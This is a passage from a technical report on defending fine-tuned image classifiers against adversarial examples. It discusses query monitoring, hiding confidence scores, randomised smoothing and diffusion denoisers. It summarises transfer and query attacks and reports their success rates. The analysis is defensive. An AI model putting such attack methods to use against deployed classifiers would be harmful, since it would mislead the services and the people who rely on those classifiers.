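Even a perfect detector of repeated queries cannot recognise an adversarial example that the attacker submits only once. The feature-matching, headless and backbone attacks all submit their examples only once, because the attacker does the optimisation on a public model, where the developer cannot see it. Li acknowledges that Blacklight cannot stop attacks prepared on a substitute model and suggests combining it with a defence against them.

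Zhang and colleagues measured the success of their 2022 attack with and without queries, which suggests how much difference monitoring could make. The table gives averages over their four collections of everyday objects. The last column shows the success of the generator's first image, the only one the attacker would have if a monitor blocked every later query.

| Attacker's aim | Architecture of the attacker's source model | Success with queries | Success with the first image alone |
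|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Same as the victim's | 72.9% | 61.2% |
| Any wrong label | Different | 70.2% | 27.1% |
| The label "TV" | Same as the victim's | 56.3% | 21.6% |
| The label "TV" | Different | 30.4% | 0.1% |

Monitoring would therefore help most against an attacker who wants a particular label and has the wrong source model. It would help least against one who has the right source model and will accept any wrong label, because most of that attack's success comes from the first image.

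These are best-case figures for the defender. Blacklight might miss some of the queries in Zhang and colleagues' attack, because each step of the search changes a compressed vector and can alter many pixels at once. Li tested two attacks that start from an adversarial example made on a substitute model. They still needed over 1,200 queries on average, and Blacklight detected both after two queries. Zhang and colleagues' attack usually needs far fewer queries than those two, so it should be tested separately.

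A monitor is also unlikely to notice someone trying to identify the source model. Blacklight compares pixels, but the label-only test by Chen and colleagues queries the model with pairs of images that have similar features and need not look alike. A developer who puts the model on customers' phones may not see the queries.

Monitoring queries complements a defence such as PubDef, which resists transferred examples but fails against query attacks. An attacker would have to get past PubDef with the first image or send further queries undetected.

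### Hiding confidence scores

Many query attacks depend on the scores that a model returns with its label. Zhang and colleagues' search compares the victim's loss on pairs of slightly different images, and the loss depends on the scores. If the service returns only "alarm clock" for both images, the attacker cannot tell which one came closer to being misclassified. Their attack does not work without scores, and they left the label-only case to future research.

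Other attacks need only labels. One approach starts with an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it gradually towards the original photograph, checking that the label stays wrong. In Li's tests on undefended ImageNet models, an older attack called NES succeeded 99% of the time with scores but only 20% with labels alone. Four newer label-only attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, with roughly as many queries as NES needed with scores. The comparison is rough because Li measured the size of each attack's changes with the norm its inventors had used.

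Hiding scores is therefore a weak defence by itself, but it may be useful alongside a monitor. The label-only attacks in Li's tests took thousands of queries per image, while Zhang and colleagues often needed only a few hundred. The extra queries give the monitor more chances to detect the attack.

Like monitoring, returning only the label does nothing against adversarial examples prepared on the source model, since the attacker doesn't use the scores. It would block the 2018 method for identifying the source model, which measures how even the scores are, but not the label-only method from 2021. It would also withhold useful information from honest users. A doctor who can see that a model is only 55% confident knows to look at the scan again, but would not get that warning from the label alone.

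### A guarantee within a radius

Randomised smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Gaussian noise makes it possible to bound the effect of any small change to the image. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 size below R can alter the result, where

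R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof works by finding the classifier that would suffer most from the attacker's change. With two classes, this is one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the change. If the change has size d, this worst classifier still gives noisy copies the original label with probability

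Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a probability. At d = 0.5 this is Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, so the original label still wins the vote. At d = 0.64 it falls to 50%, and beyond that the other label could win. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier, so it applies to any fine-tuned model. No attacker can change the prediction within the radius, even one who has the source model, the fine-tuned weights and the noise level. Dropping pixels and voting three times does not provide this guarantee.

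As with the bound that Nern and colleagues proved, the guarantee does not correct a wrong label. The developer also cannot calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network and has to estimate them from a sample of noisy copies. The guarantee therefore holds with a high probability that the developer chooses, such as 99.9%.

### How small the radius is

A radius of 0.64 is much smaller than the changes used to attack fine-tuned models. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 12.2, 19 times that radius. If an attacker spread a change of size 0.64 evenly over all 150,528 values, each would change by about 0.4/255, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

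Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet in 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius. The last column shows each radius as an equal change to every value of a 224 × 224 image.

| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
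| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.7/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 |

Even the largest radius covers an equal change of only 2/255, and the model reached it on just 12% of images. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that find this trade-off inherent in smoothed models.

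The guarantee is more useful against changes to a few pixels. A change of L2 size 1.0 could take one pixel value from 0 to 1, or alter 1,000 values by about 8/255 each. The guarantee would not cover a visible patch like those made by AdvEncoder, because completely changing a 20 × 20 patch could have an L2 size of nearly 35.

On a 32 × 32 image, a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 size of only 1.7, much closer to 0.64. But a developer cannot expect to get the same radius on a small image without losing more accuracy, because small images tolerate less noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can withstand a larger σ before their content disappears, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

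An attack outside the radius may still fail, but the developer has to test for this, as with any other defence. The test should use an attacker who averages over the random noise, for the same reason as with dropped pixels.

### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

Most fine-tuned classifiers were never trained on heavily noisy images and would misclassify many of them, which makes p_A low and the radius small or zero. The developer can clean each noisy copy with a separate pre-trained network, a denoiser, before classification. This is simpler than retraining the classifier on noisy images, which would change its weights. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as a single classifier.

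The leading version uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by gradually removing the noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that these denoisers misestimate the amount of noise, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier learned from. Its method trains the classifier to handle this difference, and the paper claims the highest certified accuracy so far for L2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This makes the defence less convenient, because the developer has to retrain the classifier.

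*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) instead focuses on the denoiser, using a method that adapts to the image over many denoising steps and keeps the robustness guarantee. The paper acknowledges that smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

Better denoisers can raise the number of images that get a guarantee, but they cannot make the radius much larger at a given noise level. Suppose a perfect denoiser lets the model give all of 10,000 noisy copies the same label. The developer can then be 99.9% sure only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, the radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(0.9993), or about 3.2σ, which is 1.6 when σ = 0.5.

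Reaching 12.2 with the same number of copies would require a σ of about 3.8, nearly four times the full range from black to white. Averaging the noisy image over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels would reduce the noise to about 0.24 but leave only a 14 × 14 thumbnail. A model might still tell a bus from a beach at that resolution, but it could hardly recognise a face or a species of bird.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomised smoothing. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies takes 10,000 passes through both networks. This may be acceptable for a few medical scans a day, but not for a service that moderates millions of photographs.

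Developers of specialised models may also have trouble finding a suitable denoiser. One trained on everyday photographs could remove details that matter in an X-ray or add false ones. The guarantee would remain valid, because it depends only on the labels that the noisy copies receive, but more of those labels would be wrong or inconsistent. The developer would need a denoiser trained on similar medical images, which may be as scarce as the classifier's own training images.
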